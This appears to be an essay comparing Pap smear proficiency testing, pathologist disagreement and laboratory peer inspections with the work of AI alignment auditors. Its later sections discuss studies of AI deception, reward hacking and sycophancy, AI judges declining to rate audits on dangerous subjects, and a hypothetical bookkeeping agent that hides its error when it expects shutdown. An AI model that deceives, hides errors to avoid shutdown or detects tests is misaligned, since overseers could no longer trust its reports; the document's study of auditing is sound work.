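| First | 10 slides in 2 hours | Retest within 45 days |
| Second | 10 slides in 2 hours | Remedial training, and a second reading of every slide the person examines |
| Third | 20 slides in 4 hours | No more Pap smears until the person completes at least 35 hours of formal education and passes another 20-slide test |

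Calling one high-grade lesion normal is also enough to fail the 20-slide test. If a laboratory does not enforce these steps, CMS can stop it from testing Pap smears.

### Why national testing began only in 2005

The main obstacle was a shortage of slides, because a glass slide can't be copied the way a pool of serum can be divided into hundreds of vials. CMS's *Medicare, Medicaid, and Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Program* (2009), a proposal to revise the test, recounts the delays. A national programme needed an estimated 26,000 slides with agreed diagnoses, and nobody bid when CDC looked for a contractor to collect them in 1993.

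Maryland began testing under the federal rules in 1995 but did not have enough slides for the rest of the country. Wisconsin gave up its plans because it could not find enough slides even for its own state. The regulations required people who read Pap smears to enrol only if an approved programme was available where they worked, so those in most states had no federal test to take.

In 1993 two consumer groups sued the health department (HHS), arguing that the test let readers work too slowly. The law said that testing should take place under normal working conditions as far as practicable. A cytotechnologist with the maximum daily workload reads 12.5 slides an hour, but the test allowed two hours for ten slides, or five an hour. A court sided with the groups in 1995, and HHS proposed cutting the time to 45 minutes. Nearly all of the roughly 760 comments it received opposed the change. An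 appeals court then allowed HHS to keep the two-hour limit if it could justify it. HHS did so in 2000, arguing that a test has more abnormal slides than a normal day's work and that the stains may look unfamiliar.

HHS's reasons were sensible, but the consumer groups had identified a weakness in the test. Haste was one of the main causes of the errors reported in 1987, and a test taken at less than half the maximum working speed cannot measure how well someone reads in a hurry.

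The Midwest Institute for Medical Education, a non-profit company in Indiana, finally won approval for a national programme in 2004, and testing began in February 2005. The American Society for Clinical Pathology (ASCP) took over the programme in 2006. CMS now lists two approved providers, ASCP and CAP.

Opposition continued after the test began. The House of Representatives voted in 2005 to suspend it and in 2008 to replace it with continuing education, but the Senate did not act on either bill.

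### Who fails

The figures for the first year come from *Final 2005 National Cytology Proficiency Testing Results*, and those for 2025 from CMS's *Cytology GYN Proficiency Testing Statistics*.

| Reader | Tested, 2005 | Failed first test, 2005 | Tested, 2025 | Failed, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cytotechnologists | 6,530 | 447 (7%) | 3,939 | 118 (3%) |
| Pathologists who work with a cytotechnologist | 5,812 | 570 (10%) | 4,413 | 143 (3%) |
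| Pathologists who work without one | 468 | 156 (33%) | 183 | 29 (16%) |
| All, including 21 temporary staff in 2005 | 12,831 | 1,177 (9%) | 8,535 | 290 (3%) |

Most people who failed in 2005 passed the second test. Only eight failed the third, and one failed the fourth.

Pathologists who work without a cytotechnologist have always done worst on the test. The comparison somewhat favors pathologists who normally work with one, because they may take the test on slides that a cytotechnologist has already screened. But they also work this way every day, so their patients get the same help.

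The failure rate may have fallen because readers learned how the scoring works, providers removed confusing slides, or weaker readers left, so the lower rate does not prove that readers have become more skilled. Crothers, Blond and Chmara (*Pap proficiency testing*, 2014) think the test discouraged pathologists who work alone from continuing to read Pap smears. In CAP Today, Mary Kass, then CAP's president, had predicted that pathologists with only a few to read would stop rather than take an annual examination. Less frequent screening and the spread of tests for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancers, also reduced the number of slides to read.

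Very few people fail repeatedly. In CAP's programme, six physicians and no cytotechnologists failed two or three retests between 2006 and 2013. Crothers and colleagues conclude that most readers are proficient and that removing the others has achieved little. They wrote on behalf of CAP, which had opposed the test, but their figures agree with the national results. The figures cannot show whether the threat of a test led some readers to study.

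### The consortium's objections

The Cytology Education and Technology Consortium, which represents six professional bodies, published its case against the examination in *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations* (Birdsong, Howell and colleagues, 2006). Five of the six bodies endorsed the paper. CAP supported the criticisms but declined to endorse the paper because CAP wanted a different programme altogether.

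The consortium wanted to test most readers every five years instead of annually. There was no evidence that a trained person's skill declines within a year, whereas an instrument can lose accuracy with each new batch of reagent. Annual tests also give competent people more opportunities to fail by chance. The table shows how often they would fail, assuming that each answer is either right or wrong, errors are independent, and the pass mark is 90 per cent.

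| Share of slides the reader gets right | Passes a 10-slide test | Passes a 20-slide test | Passes within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 80% | 38% | 21% | 69% |

A reader who is right 95 per cent of the time fails about one first test in eleven, and over ten years has a 59 per cent chance of failing at least one. Retests keep such readers from losing their work after one failed test, but they let most of the weaker readers pass too. A longer test helps mainly because more weak readers fail it.

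Good readers have sometimes failed tests elsewhere too. *Evaluation of proficiency testing as a method of assessing competence* describes a regional scheme with 17 laboratories and an overall pass rate of 96.4 per cent. Seven people in that scheme who had passed six rounds missed an abnormal smear in the seventh.

In 2006 a federal advisory committee recommended a test of 20 slides every three years. CMS proposed a longer interval and more slides in its 2009 revision, but the regulations still require a ten-slide test every year.

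The consortium had a more serious objection to the slides themselves. Cytologists often disagree about the same slide, so even if three experts agree on an answer, other competent readers may not. In one workshop, 94 per cent of participants recognised one low-grade slide, but only 67 per cent recognised another. A reader's result could therefore depend on which set of slides they received.

The remedy is field validation, in which the provider tries each slide on ordinary readers before using it in a graded test. Birdsong and colleagues describe a programme that required at least 20 responses per slide, with at least 90 per cent in the right broad group (unsatisfactory, harmless or abnormal) and a standard error of no more than 5 percentage points. A slide with exactly 20 responses would need at least 19 correct to meet both conditions. More than half of the unsatisfactory slides failed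 validation, as did 9 per cent of the conventionally prepared high-grade slides, even though experts had already agreed on all of them.

CAP now validates its slides in this way. At least three referees and 20 participants must first examine each one, according to Khalbuss, Pantanowitz and Parwani's *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* (2011). Providers must also keep monitoring slides, because stains fade and glass gets scratched. The federal rules still require only the three pathologists and, for lesions, the biopsy.

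The consortium argued convincingly that pathologists should lose fewer points for confusing low-grade and high-grade lesions. By 2006, doctors examined the cervix directly in either case, so the distinction made less difference to the patient's next step. The consortium also wanted to give 0 points instead of −5 for calling a high-grade lesion normal, and saw no reason to penalise that mistake more than the opposite one. With that change, someone could miss a cancer on a ten-slide test and still pass. A missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary examination, so a heavier penalty is reasonable if the test provider has validated the slide well.

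The consortium's broadest objection was that the law tested individuals at all. Readers who are unsure of a slide usually ask a colleague, so testing them alone does not reproduce normal working conditions. Birdsong and colleagues preferred to test the whole laboratory, which would also show whether its own checks worked.

CMS replied that the statute plainly requires individual testing. It also pointed to results from Maryland, where some individuals and groups, such as pathologists working without cytotechnologists, failed more often. A single score for each laboratory would probably have hidden these differences. Testing the laboratory as a whole is better for judging the report a patient receives, while testing individuals can show who needs training.

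### Do test scores predict everyday work?

In 1995, CDC commissioned a study to find out. For each participant, a contractor rescreened about 500 slides that the participant had already read at work, and used the differences between the two readings to score everyday performance. The participants also took two tests, one with ten glass slides and one with images on a computer.

Keenlyside, Collins and colleagues (1999), in *Do proficiency test results correlate with the work performance of screeners*, report results for 81 readers and slides from 40,245 women. About nine in ten of the routine slides were normal, so they adjusted the work scores to account for the different mix of slides in the tests. The rank correlation between readers' test scores and work scores was 0.24, both for tests using glass slides and for tests using computer images. A correlation of 1 would mean that the tests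 and the everyday work ranked the readers in the same order, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated.

CMS called this a moderate correlation, meaning that it was unlikely to be due to chance. Marshall Austin, then president of the American Society of Cytopathology, told CAP Today that such tests "don't really correspond to how people are actually doing on the job". Chance is indeed an unlikely explanation, but a correlation of 0.24 is too weak for judging individuals. If the scores follow a bell curve, a reader in the top half on the test has about a 58 per cent chance of being in the top half at work, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

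Some of the weakness in the correlation is unavoidable with a ten-slide test. Suppose readers' true accuracy averages 95 per cent, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Chance alone gives scores on a ten-slide test a standard deviation of about 7 points, so even a perfect measure of everyday accuracy would have a correlation of only about 0.4 with the scores. Other faults in the study probably weakened the correlation further. Nobody had field-validated the test slides or images, and the answers for the rescreened slides lacked the agreement of three pathologists, so some of the apparent errors may have been the rescreeners' own.

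Another finding from the study raises doubts about how hard the examination is. In everyday work, readers had called about 15 per cent of the high-grade lesions normal. Every test set contains at least one high-grade slide, and a reader who calls it normal automatically fails. If readers missed high-grade lesions as often in the examination, at least 15 per cent of them would fail. Only 9 per cent failed in 2005, and about 3 per cent do now.

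Readers may concentrate harder during a test, and the slides are probably easier than those in routine work. Kass described Maryland's test slides as "clear-cut cases", and field validation removes slides that competent readers disagree about. Removing them makes the test fairer but leaves out many of the slides on which patients are most likely to get a wrong result.

The study gave no reason to prefer glass slides to computer images as a predictor of everyday work. Participants preferred glass by about two to one, partly because the computer was slow and sometimes failed to focus. Digital images have practical advantages, since every reader sees the same image and it can't fade or break. In a later study, 111 people in Maryland took both kinds of test. The researchers concluded that the results would be equivalent if the provider validated both sets of material, but the regulations still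 specify glass.

### An examination for AI auditors

Reading transcripts is the part of an AI auditor's job most like reading slides. An examiner could give each auditor 20 transcripts to classify as showing serious deception, a minor misleading statement, honest behaviour or too little evidence to judge. To certify auditors with this test, the examiner would need a bank of validated cases, categories that auditors agree on, and evidence that scores predict the quality of real audits.

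The field has raw material for the bank but no validated cases. Anyone can generate transcripts from the public AuditBench models, but a model with a planted behaviour won't show it in every transcript. The closest equivalent to a biopsy is a record of what the model did in the test environment. The examiner could leave out cases where the record is inconclusive, but that would make the test easier than the job, as in cytology.

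Field validation would be feasible even in a small profession. To collect 20 responses on each of 100 transcripts, an examiner would need 2,000 readings, or ten each from 200 auditors. It could gather them by adding a few unscored transcripts to every examination. Transcripts are easy to copy, unlike glass slides, so the examiner would not face the kind of shortage that delayed the Pap test. But they would also leak easily, so the examiner would need a steady supply of new ones.

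Auditors do not yet have agreed categories. Petrova and Burden's judge model and human raters seldom marked the same specific faults, so a published rubric with worked examples would have to come before any pass mark. The examiner should be free to revise the categories as practice changes, because pathologists were still losing points over a distinction between lesions after it had become less important to patients' care.

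No study appears to have tested whether an auditor's examination score predicts the quality of that person's work. Such a study could follow the CDC's design, with independent readers rescoring transcripts from each auditor's past jobs and comparing the results with the examination scores. If the true correlation were again 0.24, it would need about 130 auditors to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the field has a few hundred full-time staff, so 130 would be a large share of them.

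Until someone has that evidence, an examination is better suited to identifying who needs training than to deciding who may work. CMS started in a similar way in 2005, when it emphasised education and gave readers until the end of 2006 to pass.

The same examination could be used sooner on the AI judges that score many transcripts. An evaluator can run a judge on thousands of validated cases, which would nearly eliminate the chance that makes a ten-slide test so unreliable.

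Investigators who search a model for hidden behaviour share tools and ideas, so an individual examination suits this work less well. Proficiency testing of the whole organisation would reflect it better. If an accreditor does examine individuals, it should start with auditors whose conclusions nobody else checks. In cytology, pathologists who screened slides without a colleague's help failed most often.

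## Managing disagreement between expert readers

Federal rules require proficiency testing for people who read Pap smears, but not for most diagnosis from tissue, such as deciding whether a breast biopsy shows cancer. The diagnosis of a biopsy is an expert's judgement that no instrument can supply, so pathologists check one another's work and researchers measure how often they agree. AI evaluators who read transcripts for signs of deception have the same difficulty.

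### Measuring agreement

Suppose two readers examine the same 100 slides. Each calls 10 of them abnormal, and they agree on 90.

| | Second reader: abnormal | Second reader: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: abnormal | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First reader: normal | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Agreement of 90 per cent sounds high, but two people who each picked 10 slides at random would agree on 82 per cent on average (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

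kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On a widely used scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", though these names are only conventions. In the example, the readers agreed on only five of the 15 slides that at least one of them called abnormal.

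Kappa can mislead when nearly all the cases are alike. In *Independent Multicentre Validation of the ‘Six‐Point’ Model for Malignant Transformation Risk*, a study of mouth lesions, readers agreed on 91 per cent of samples about whether the cell nuclei were unusually dark, but kappa was only 0.33. Readers in an earlier study agreed on only 49 per cent, with a similar kappa of 0.32. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their limits, found kappas near zero for rare violations despite high raw agreement. If two readers each flag a different one of the same 100 transcripts, they agree on 98 per cent, but their kappa is −0.01. A report should therefore print the table of counts as well as the kappa.

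### Poor agreement in the middle categories

*Interobserver reproducibility of cervical cytologic and histologic interpretations* (Stoler and Schiffman, 2001) used specimens from an American trial of women with equivocal or mildly abnormal Pap smears. A pathologist at a clinical centre read each specimen, and a reviewer who did not know the result read it again. Kappa was 0.46 for both the 4,948 slides of loose cells and the 2,237 small biopsies, and 0.49 for the 535 larger pieces of tissue. For the tissue specimens, agreement was worst on the less severe readings. Biopsy readings were no more reproducible than smear readings, even though the federal Pap smear examination relies on biopsies to confirm its answers.

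Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, asked 115 pathologists in eight states to read 60 breast biopsies each, from a set of 240. Three experts had already read all 240 independently and then met to agree on a reference diagnosis for each. Atypia and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) fall between benign tissue and invasive cancer. In atypia, abnormal cells raise the risk of cancer, and in DCIS, abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts. The last column of the table, based on figures reported in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, shows how often pathologists in another study repeated their own diagnosis when they saw the same material months later.

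| Diagnosis | 115 pathologists matched the reference | Three experts matched it before their meetings | Pathologists matched their own earlier diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 87% | 91% | Not given |
| Atypia | 48% | 80% | 53% |
| DCIS | 84% | 97% | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% | 92% |

Pathologists who re-read cases of atypia contradicted their own earlier diagnoses almost half the time, so differences between pathologists explain only part of the disagreement. The experts' figures overstate their accuracy, because the reference diagnoses came from their own discussions. Elmore and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no evidence that the experts' classifications predict patients' outcomes better than the participants' do.

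Participants matched the reference in 75 per cent of all readings. This figure does not measure accuracy in ordinary diagnosis, because the set deliberately included many difficult cases, and participants saw one slide per case and could not consult a colleague.

*Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, a newer study of skin tumours, found a similar pattern among experts who each read 792 slides. Agreement (kappa) was 0.74 for moles and 0.73 for invasive melanoma, but 0.43 for non-invasive melanoma. One expert diagnosed non-invasive melanoma on 4.7 per cent of the slides and another on 18.6 per cent. The panel had no majority diagnosis for 33 per cent of the thinnest invasive melanomas, compared with under 3.5 per cent of thicker ones.

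Experts' standards can also shift over time. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which pathologists re-read atypical moles 20 years after the first diagnosis, without knowing that diagnosis. They called about a third of the moles melanoma.

### Second readings, conferences and referral

The College of American Pathologists first published a guideline on interpretive diagnostic errors in 2016. Its 2026 update, *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction*, strongly recommends that pathologists have procedures for reviewing cases and review them in time to affect the patient's care. Ideally, an independent pathologist with at least equal expertise reads the case before the laboratory releases the report. If the second reading comes later, treatment may already have started, and the patient may have seen a wrong diagnosis.

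In their update, Dintzis, Raab and colleagues (2026) based the first recommendation on 52 studies. Forty were retrospective, none was a randomised trial, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate. Error rates ranged from 0.1 to 10 per cent, depending on the cases and the method of review. This is good evidence that second readers find discrepancies, but weaker evidence that patients do better, because the reviewers looked mainly at error rates rather than patients' health. Dintzis and colleagues add that second readings take time, may delay reports and can cause tension between colleagues.

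Laboratories cannot re-read every case, so they often re-read those that the first pathologist found difficult. Elmore and colleagues' figures partly support this practice. Participants matched the reference in 62 per cent of the readings they rated difficult and 81 per cent of those they rated easier. But they rated many more readings as easier, so these accounted for about 920 of the roughly 1,700 disagreements. A laboratory with similar results would miss more than half of its disagreements if it re-read only the difficult cases, so it should also re-read a random sample.

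At a consensus conference, several pathologists discuss a hard case and try to agree on a diagnosis, but some cases remain unsettled. In *Diagnostic impact and reproducibility of p53 immunohistochemistry in Barrett's oesophagus*, a Dutch panel used a stain to look for signs of developing cancer in the gullet and could not agree on the result for 64 of 1,704 biopsies. Among thirteen of the pathologists who had all read the same 316 biopsies, kappa was about 0.7 for the clearest patterns but 0.05 for the "equivocal" category, so they agreed on which samples were unclear barely more often than chance would predict.

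CAP also recommends calibration slides, shared criteria and grading systems with fewer categories. *Can we improve the diagnosis of invasion in encapsulated follicular-patterned thyroid tumors?* tested some of these measures with 211 participants and 69 thyroid tumours. After a training lecture, agreement (kappa) rose from 0.20 to 0.25. Merging the five possible answers into two raised it more, to 0.33 before the lecture and 0.42 after it. Merging categories makes sense if patients in them would get the same treatment, but otherwise it only hides the disagreement.

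Difficult cases can also go to a specialist. *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists* reports that a melanoma unit disagreed in some way with the original diagnosis in 56 per cent of 121 cases, and changed five from benign to melanoma. The specialists worked with clinicians and had clinical findings, so better information may explain some of the changes. Many discrepancies make little difference to treatment. In *Inter-institutional pathology consultations for breast cancer*, a Canadian study of 93 randomly chosen consultations, only 11 per cent had a discrepancy that oncologists agreed was of medium or high clinical importance.

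### Agreement and correctness

When nothing better than a pathologist's opinion exists, researchers use agreement between readers as a sign of validity, according to *Grading systems in head and neck dysplasia*. Agreement is a reasonable minimum requirement, since readers who contradict each other can't all be right. But readers with the same training may share the same mistake.

Laboratories can look for mistakes that readers share by comparing Pap smear readings with later biopsies. In *Reproducibility of subclassification of squamous intraepithelial lesions*, four readers graded lesions on conventional smears and liquid-based slides. Agreement between readers was higher on the liquid-based slides (kappa 0.63) than on the conventional smears (0.48), but the liquid-based readings matched the biopsies no better. Biopsies found a high-grade lesion after 36 per cent of the low-grade readings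 on liquid-based slides, compared with 15 per cent on conventional smears.

*Biopsy correlates of abnormal cervical cytology* (2001) reports on 317 women who had an equivocal smear, a normal repeat smear and then a biopsy. Only 30 per cent had normal tissue. Most of the abnormalities were mild, but 18 women had moderate or severe precancer. A smear can miss the abnormal area, so the readers were not necessarily at fault.

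Biopsies also have to be interpreted, as Stoler and Schiffman's results show. If pathologists disagree about whether a biopsy shows moderate or severe precancer, they can stain it for a protein called p16. According to *Persistent High-Risk HPV Positivity Without Confirmed CIN2+*, current criteria recommend the stain for such disputes but not for routine use on biopsies that look negative or only mildly abnormal.

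Laboratories also track how often they amend their reports. The rate is hard to interpret alone, because a laboratory that never re-reads a slide will seldom find anything to amend. A difference between laboratories' rates of abnormal results is another warning sign. *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening* describes four American laboratories that called between 3.8 and 9.9 per cent of smears abnormal in similar populations. They probably used different thresholds, but the rates can't show whose was best.

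### Agreement in alignment audits

Several studies measured how well people and AI judges agree in alignment audits, which look for deception and other unacceptable conduct. *Four Bridges* (2026) and *Lies We Can See* (2026) examined AI agents that could deceive one another in games and social encounters, while *LH-Deception* (2025) examined long interactions. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) compared AI judges on individual responses. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) and *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) each used three AI judges, the first to score Petri audits and the second to score agents in a simulated New York. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) covered a wider range of undesirable behaviour.

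The table gives kappas, except for *Four Bridges* and *Audit tools of the trade*, which report Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that works for more than two readers.

| Study | What readers judged | Between people | Between AI judges | Between people and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Four Bridges* | Type of deception, 24 runs | 0.71 | – | – |
| *Lies We Can See* | Verbal and non-verbal deception, 48 logs | 0.79 | – | 0.71 |
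| *EUDAIMONIA* | Violations of a rubric, 90 items | 0.76 | – | 0.71 |
| *LH-Deception* | Deception, 155 rounds | – | – | 0.73 |
| *Confidently Deceptive* | Deception, 600 responses | – | 0.39–0.80 | – |
| *Audit tools of the trade* | Harmful compliance, reward hacking and sycophancy | – | 0.63–0.75 | – |
| *CONSCIENTIA* | Pursuit of a goal, 200 runs | – | 0.62–0.76 | – |
| *CONSCIENTIA* | Susceptibility to manipulation, 200 runs | – | 0.13–0.30 | – |

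Many of these figures are higher than Stoler and Schiffman's, but that doesn't necessarily mean deception is easier to recognise than precancer, because the studies used different categories and mixtures of easy and hard cases. *Confidently Deceptive* also found that its main AI judge caught 89 per cent of the responses that most annotators called deceptive. That comparison left out responses that people had labelled "unclear", which improves the judge's result in the same way that leaving out atypia would improve pathologists' results.

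*Lies We Can See* and *EUDAIMONIA* both found that AI judges agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another. This is a fair argument for using AI judges at scale, but agreement can be weak on one criterion even when the overall figure is high. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three AI judges with a human consensus on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. The judges' kappas ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 overall and from 0.34 to 1.00 on individual criteria.

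AI judges sometimes decline to give a rating. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used two AI judges to rate how an auditing model had conducted 893 audits. Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of them, mostly about cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and GPT-5.6 Sol declined nine. When one judge declined, the researchers used the other's score alone if they had one. As a result, many audits on the most dangerous subjects had no second rating.

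Human readers also make mistakes. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) had a human judge 30 audits, including deliberately chosen borderline cases, without seeing the AI verdicts. The human and one of the AI judges agreed on seven out of ten audits. The researchers attributed one disagreement to the human, who had ignored minor file edits although the rubric counted every edit. Treating the human label as ground truth would have counted that error against the AI judge.

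### What auditors can adopt

AI evaluators could adopt second readings with little change. They should recheck a random sample of transcripts, as laboratories do with negative Pap smears. A second reader who has not seen the first verdicts should also re-read the doubtful transcripts before the report goes out. If the first reader was an AI judge, the second should be a person or a very different model.

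*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tried an entry test for AI judges, using two sets of 30 items. People had labelled the items and resolved their disagreements by discussion. To pass, a judge had to reach a kappa of at least 0.70 on both sets, and people could reject no more than 15 per cent of its accusations of lying. Only two candidates passed. An accreditor would need many more items, especially borderline ones. People should also re-read old transcripts occasionally to see whether their own standards have changed.

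Consensus meetings would help most where the rubric is unclear. In *Four Bridges*, annotators disagreed mostly over whether the agent under study or another agent had first proposed a plan that put someone in the "death room", and over whether a deceptive act still counted if the agent later disclosed more. Clearer rubric wording and worked examples could settle both questions, and the evaluator should then rescore the earlier transcripts.

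Amended reports need an extra safeguard, because the developer usually sees a draft and has an interest in what it says. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. An evaluator could log every change made after the developer saw the draft, and the reason for it, so that an inspector could check whether verdicts had softened. Referral to outside specialists would be harder to arrange, since the field is small and contracts often keep transcripts confidential.

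Above all, auditors lack an equivalent of the biopsy. An unsure pathologist can often ask for more tissue, and the patient's later health may show who was right. An auditor may never learn whether a model's false statement was a lie or a mistake. A successful deception may go unnoticed after release, and the developer may replace the model before its behaviour causes visible harm. Models with planted behaviours can be used to test the readers, but they cannot settle a dispute about a transcript from another model.

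Unlike pathologists, auditors can run the same case again with one detail changed. If a bookkeeping agent reports its error when nothing is at stake but hides it when it expects to be shut down, an innocent mistake becomes a less likely explanation. The evidence is still indirect, and the model may have recognised the test.

Where a dispute remains, the evaluator should publish it rather than settle it by a vote. Suppose all the readers call 12 of 2,000 runs deceptive and disagree about another 30. The report can then give a range, from 0.6 per cent if none of the disputed runs count as deceptive to 2.1 per cent if all of them do.

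## Inspecting laboratories with working peers

CAP inspects laboratories using volunteer pathologists and technologists who do the same work in their own laboratories. They go through a laboratory's records, equipment and staffing to judge whether physicians can rely on its work in general, whereas a pathologist who re-reads a colleague's slides sees one case at a time. In 2003, CAP inspected and accredited a Baltimore hospital laboratory that was releasing unreliable HIV and hepatitis results.

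### How a CAP inspection works

The College of American Pathologists (CAP) inspects each laboratory every two years. According to its *Inspector Training* page, the team leader may call the director of a complex laboratory three to four months before its anniversary date. The two estimate how long each part of the inspection will take and decide which specialists the team needs. In the United States, CAP tells laboratories the date of a routine inspection no more than two weeks ahead.

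Another laboratory supplies the inspection team. A board-certified pathologist or a scientist with a doctorate leads the team, and the other members are experienced laboratory professionals. Inspectors must complete a training course. For a few complex disciplines, such as molecular pathology, CAP adds specialist inspectors approved by its scientific committees.

The team works from checklists. The College of American Pathologists publishes 21 for different disciplines and updates them every year with input from more than 500 pathologists and other experts. Before the visit, it gives the laboratory and the team a list customised to the tests the laboratory performs, "so there are no surprises". The 2022 edition added an icon to each requirement for a written policy or procedure, so that inspectors know to ask for the document, according to the College's *Latest CAP Accreditation Checklists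 Feature Enhancements to Streamline Inspection Process* (2022).

During the visit, inspectors read documents, watch staff work, question them and follow samples through the testing process, according to *A look inside a CAP laboratory audit* by LetsGetChecked, a testing company with CAP-accredited laboratories. To trace an HIV test, for example, an inspector might pick a three-month-old result and ask for the physician's order, the technologist's training record, the instrument's readings, the control results for that run, any confirmatory test and the final report. If the technologist's training is dated after the run, or a control was out of range, the inspector has found a fault that the written procedures wouldn't show.

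CAP sorts deficiencies into two grades. A Phase I deficiency is unlikely to cause serious harm, and the laboratory must explain in writing how it has dealt with the problem. A Phase II deficiency could seriously affect patients or staff, so the laboratory must also send evidence of the correction. The laboratory has 30 days to respond, and CAP reviews the response before issuing a certificate. The laboratory also fills in a critique of the inspection.

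In the year between visits, the laboratory inspects itself using materials from CAP. This helps staff who want to find their own mistakes, but a supervisor who hides a fault from outside inspectors can also leave it out of the self-inspection.

### The case for and against peers

Not every laboratory has peer inspectors. PathologyOutlines, a reference website for pathologists, notes that state health department staff usually carry out government inspections, and that COLA, another accreditor, sends its own surveyors, most of them medical technologists.

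Peers have current knowledge, and someone who ran the same kind of analyser last week knows which warnings busy staff are tempted to ignore. Volunteers are also cheap, since the College of American Pathologists (CAP) has to cover their expenses but not a full-time salary. They also take ideas back to their own laboratories. CAP's *Laboratory Accreditation Manual* (2023) lists peer review and year-round education among the programme's means of improving laboratories. CAP's *Peer Inspections* says that its inspectors examine every discipline thoroughly, while other accreditors may offer only a high-level overview. CAP is describing a service it sells, but the advantage in technical knowledge is plausible, especially for specialised tests.

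The main objection is that peers have reasons to be polite. CAP calls its system "reciprocal", and an inspector who criticises another laboratory harshly may expect the same treatment later. Inspectors may also be friends of the people they inspect, or compete with them for business. An occasional volunteer also sees few laboratories, while a full-time surveyor can compare dozens, and a training course cannot fully replace that experience.

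Government surveyors can be lenient too. CMS told Congress in 2004 that it preferred education to punishment and usually let laboratories correct their problems before it took action. This approach suits staff who make honest mistakes, but it is much less effective when supervisors are hiding problems.

### Maryland General Hospital

In June 2002 the laboratory at Maryland General Hospital in Baltimore began using three Labotech analysers, made by Adaltis, for HIV and hepatitis tests. Steven Gutman, who directed the FDA's office for diagnostic devices, told Congress that the Labotech was an "open system". The manufacturer did not specify which tests to run on it, so each laboratory had to program the conditions and procedures for its own tests. Each laboratory was therefore responsible for finding its own mistakes in setting up a test.

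*Maryland lab case little to learn, lots to remember* (Paxton, 2005), an article in CAP's own magazine, reports that the controls gave plenty of warning, but staff edited the control values into the acceptable range and released patients' results. Staff also ignored confirmatory tests that contradicted the laboratory's findings.

Several inspections failed to uncover this. Tunis (2004) gave Congress CMS's timeline in *Laboratory Operations at Maryland General Hospital*. In November 2002 the state finished investigating a complaint about another matter and cited two condition-level deficiencies (failures to meet one of CLIA's main requirements), in the director's duties and in quality assurance. In April 2003 CAP's routine inspection found only minor deficiencies in management and quality assurance. Teresa Williams, who worked in the laboratory, and several colleagues had also complained anonymously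 to the state, but the state did not identify the problem.

The Advocate's *Maryland hospital's suspect lab had received highest rating* (2004), citing the *Baltimore Sun*, reported that CAP gave the laboratory its highest rating in July 2003. The certificate was called "Accredited with Distinction". The rating is less damning than it sounds, because Elijah Cummings's *Introduction of the Clinical Laboratory Compliance Improvement Act of 2004* (2004) says that every CAP-accredited laboratory normally received that certificate. Cummings represented the hospital's district in Congress and requested the hearings on the case.

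The laboratory stopped using the analysers for HIV and hepatitis in August 2003 but did not warn patients. That December another employee, Kristin Turner, complained to the authorities in writing about the tests. One of the machines had splashed her with patients' samples, and she later alleged that this had infected her with HIV and hepatitis. Westgard's *Maryland General*, an analysis on a website about laboratory quality control, says that she had noticed problems with the HIV instrument almost as soon as she started work.

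State inspectors finished a new investigation on 23 January 2004 and found serious deficiencies in quality control for the two tests. The hospital didn't tell the public until March, around the time the *Baltimore Sun* published the story. Maryland's health secretary, Nelson Sabatini, said the hospital should have notified people in January, according to Capital News Service's *State officials say hospital took too long* (2004). A hospital spokesman replied that an earlier announcement would have alarmed patients who might not have been affected.

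Later that month, a joint team of state and federal inspectors found six condition-level deficiencies. According to Cummings, the inspectors concluded that staff had falsified control results and reported patients' results after the controls failed. CMS withdrew the laboratory's deemed status. CAP learned of the problems from the news, inspected again in April and suspended the accreditation of the chemistry and point-of-care testing departments for 30 days.

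*The Advocate* reported in April that more than 2,200 results might be wrong, but as the hospital checked its records, later accounts put the number of questionable results at about 460. The hospital contacted several thousand patients, and retesting confirmed the overwhelming majority of the original results, although the laboratory had no good reason to trust them. With most of its results correct, the laboratory might even have passed proficiency tests in that period, since a round has only five samples.

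The FDA tentatively blamed the laboratory rather than the machine, about 2,500 of which were in use worldwide. But it was still investigating and had only just learned of two earlier reports of problems in Europe. Ronald Lepoff, who chaired CAP's accreditation commission, blamed staff cuts and an administrator who had apparently taken control from the laboratory director. His organisation had missed the failure, so he had some interest in blaming the hospital. However, the joint inspection also found that the hospital's governing body did not know about the faulty equipment, and that administrators had failed to act on complaints or the loss of contracts.

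Congress held hearings in May and July, where witnesses described supervisors who hid problems from inspectors and retaliated against employees who complained. The agencies had also failed to share what they knew. The state did not contact CMS about the January findings until 8 March, when reporters were already asking questions. By September the laboratory met Medicare's requirements again, according to The Advocate's *Maryland hospital lab is back in compliance after suspect HIV tests* (2004).

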